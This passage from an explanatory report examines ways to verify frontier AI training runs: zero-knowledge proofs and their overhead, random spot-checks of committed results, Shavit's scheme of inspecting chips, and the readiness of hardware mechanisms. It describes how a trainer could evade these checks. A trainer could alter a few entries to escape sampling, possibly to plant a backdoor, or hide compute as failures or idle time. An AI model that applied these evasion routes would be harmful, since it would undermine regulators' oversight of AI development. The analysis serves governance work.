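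Memory also sets a limit. VeriLoRA allocated 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory for one step on a 7-billion-parameter model. Scaled up to the reference run, that would be about 3 exabytes per step, or 370 times the cluster's memory. The trainer can process this data in pieces. But to prove steps in any order, it needs the training state at the start of each step, and keeping all one million states would take 12 exabytes of storage. It could keep fewer checkpoints and recalculate the states in between, but only if its training is exactly reproducible.

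### How much faster could proofs become?

Proving every step with 10% overhead would require the proof's overhead factor to fall from 1,000 to 0.1, a ten-thousandfold improvement. Xia and colleagues review several ways to speed up proofs.

Most proof programs leave the GPU's matrix units, called tensor cores, idle. TensorZKP uses them by splitting the large numbers in a proof into many small ones that they can multiply. It reports running 36 times as fast as a proof program on ordinary GPU units. If a training proof gained as much, the overhead factor would fall from 1,000 to about 28, and a 10% budget would cover one step in 280. That is a large assumption, because TensorZKP uses a different kind of proof from VeriLoRA. MORPH does something similar on Google's TPUs. It is up to ten times as fast as a GPU program for one common operation, but only matches the GPU for the elliptic-curve operation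 that dominates many commitments.

**Number formats suited to proofs.** If the model trained in integers that the proof could use directly, training would produce the witness and the trainer would not need to recalculate it. Removing that stage would make VeriLoRA only about 1.2 times faster at 2,048 tokens, and zkLLM 1.8 times faster. Small integers could bring a larger gain by reducing the computation in the rest of the proof. The company Attestable reports on its own blog that it proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100, using 8-bit integers. If the model uses all its parameters for each token, that is roughly 120 times slower than the GPU speed assumed for the reference run. This result covers only inference. Training in 8-bit integers is harder, as the higher loss of Gensyn's model showed.

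**Specialised chips.** Some chip designs are reported to be more than a thousand times as fast as a CPU, but the relevant comparison for a company that owns GPUs is with a GPU. PipeSC's reported speedup is 2,756 times over a CPU but only 5 times over a GPU program. UniZK's is 97 times over a CPU and 46 times over a GPU program. Even a 46-fold speedup would leave the overhead at 22 times the training compute, which is about 220 times the 10% budget. Proof methods also change so fast that a chip may be obsolete before it ships, as Xia and colleagues point out.

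Multiplying these gains would overstate the total speedup, because several of them speed up the same operations. The gain for a complete proof is also often much smaller than the gain for one part of it. One programmable chip made a hash-based commitment proof up to 65 times as fast, but the complete proof system built around it ran only 3.85 times as fast. Faster proofs may well make it practical to prove samples of hundreds or thousands of steps, but nothing that Xia and colleagues review comes close to making it practical to prove every step at this scale.

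### Checking a few entries of a few steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs could be used to verify frontier runs while adding 2 to 10% to the trainer's costs. Their plan avoids proving most of the computation.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results for every layer and step.
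3. A device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between machines. This makes it harder for the trainer to commit to calculations that never took place.
4. The auditor picks a step, a table of results and some random entries in that table.
5. The trainer repeats the step on its GPUs and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

The proof describes the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding, so the trainer doesn't need to convert the model to fixed-point numbers. However, the trainer has to make training exactly reproducible, which accounts for most of the estimated overhead. This requirement slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. The total overhead for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B is an estimate.

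If at least 1% of a table's entries are wrong, checking 4,605 at random will almost always find an error, since $0.99^{4605}$ is about $10^{-20}$. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In the reference run, the largest matrix product in each block has 8.5 trillion output entries per step. If the auditor treated them as one table, it would check about one entry in two billion, and a trainer that altered a million entries would have a 0.05% chance of being caught. It is unclear whether so few changes could plant a useful backdoor, but a sumcheck would catch even one altered entry. Random checking has a low overhead partly because its guarantee is weaker, so it is misleading to compare that overhead with the estimate of 500,000 for proving everything.

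The same system could enforce a limit on the total computation used in training. The trainer publishes the limit in advance, and each proof updates a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. Regulators already use such thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-fiftieth of the reference run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. That depends on solving thirteen open problems, including how to match network traffic exactly to the model's tables. Their plan doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. They call a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with a million parameters the riskiest step and say nobody has demonstrated one. zkDL and Kaizen proved training steps for networks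 with ten million parameters in fixed-point arithmetic, so the claim presumably refers to native floating-point training. The paper now has a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

### Inspected chips and a jointly trusted cluster

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) ruled out multi-party training and cryptographic proofs as too inefficient for enforcing rules on large training runs. Proving every step of such a run is still too inefficient, although the largest model whose training has been proved this way is now much larger than in 2023.

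In his alternative, firmware on each AI chip saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments and records a hash of the copy. The timing is random because a trainer who knew it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The trainer also keeps a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the trainer has to produce a transcript that accounts for every hash they find.

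The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If they inspect chips every 30 days, the number they need each time is

$$s\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)},\qquad q=\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the desired chance of detection, and $q$ is the chance that one inspected chip holds incriminating weights. $H$ is the compute limit, $a$ is the amount of compute one chip can do in a day, $T$ is 30 days, $C$ is the number of chips, and $f$ is the number of saved copies per chip per day. The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because copies from the first half of such a run prove nothing.

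If the limit is 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the size of the reference run, and there are ten million H100s worldwide, then Shavit's value of one copy every ten days gives a $q$ of about 0.9%. A 90% chance of detection then requires 250 inspections a month, or about 3,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so three inspectors might be enough. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would require about 76,000 inspections a year.

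Somebody also has to check that the transcripts are true without learning the trainer's secrets. According to Ansari's summary, Shavit proposes a neutral cluster that both sides trust, where they can replay parts of the run. The cluster could be fairly small. With 1,000 H100s, 1% of the reference cluster, replaying 100 steps would take about 35 hours. But both sides have to trust its hardware and software completely, and the trainer has to send its most valuable files there.

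Later proposals have kept this idea. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests building a mutually verified data centre and putting special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres, and describes this as possible within a few years of serious effort. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively prefers checking in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as the second choice if they mature enough to become the better option.

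### What was ready in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware-based mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms most relevant to training runs received the following ratings.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Currently deployable for coarse detection |
| Registry of AI chips | Near-term |
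| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires research and development |
| Attestation by AI chips, secure enough for regulators | Requires research and development |
| Counters on the chip that measure total compute | Requires research and development |
| Training that starts only after several governments sign | Speculative |

The mechanisms that treaties would most need are therefore among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to be in enough chips. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the counters everywhere.

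The evidence behind the rating for attestation is partly out of date. Ansari relies on an older source for the claim that confidential computing doesn't work across several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid have since measured it on eight. The rating still seems right, because a regulator has to worry about a trainer with physical access to thousands of machines.

### Runs that nobody declares

A proof, a signed report or a record of joint training covers only the run that the trainer declared, so none of the four families of methods can show that the trainer didn't also train a second model elsewhere.

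To rule out a second run, a verifier has to account for how the developer's chips were used. Suppose a developer owns the 100,000 GPUs of the reference run for a year, or 876 million GPU-hours. A perfect proof of the declared run would cover 347 million of those hours. The remaining 529 million would be enough for another run one and a half times as large.

The developer will say it used those hours to serve customers, run experiments or repair machines, and the verifier needs evidence for that too. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for showing that a data centre isn't doing frontier training, without revealing what it does instead. They rely on compartmentalization, a property that inference is supposed to have and frontier training is supposed to lack. This is presumably because separate groups of chips can answer different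 users independently, while chips that train one model must keep exchanging updates.

Chips that the verifier doesn't know about are a bigger problem. Shavit's scheme depends on tracking chips from the few factories that can make them, but hundreds of thousands had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features it needs. Electricity use can reveal a large hidden data centre, since the reference cluster would draw about 140 megawatts, but it can't distinguish training from other heavy computing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power and network data. Nobody has systematically tested it on a trainer that was trying to disguise its work, and its accuracy falls when the trainer spreads the job over several cloud providers.

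The accounting also has to be precise. One per cent of the developer's yearly GPU-hours is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold. A developer could hide that much computation by reporting it as failures and idle time.
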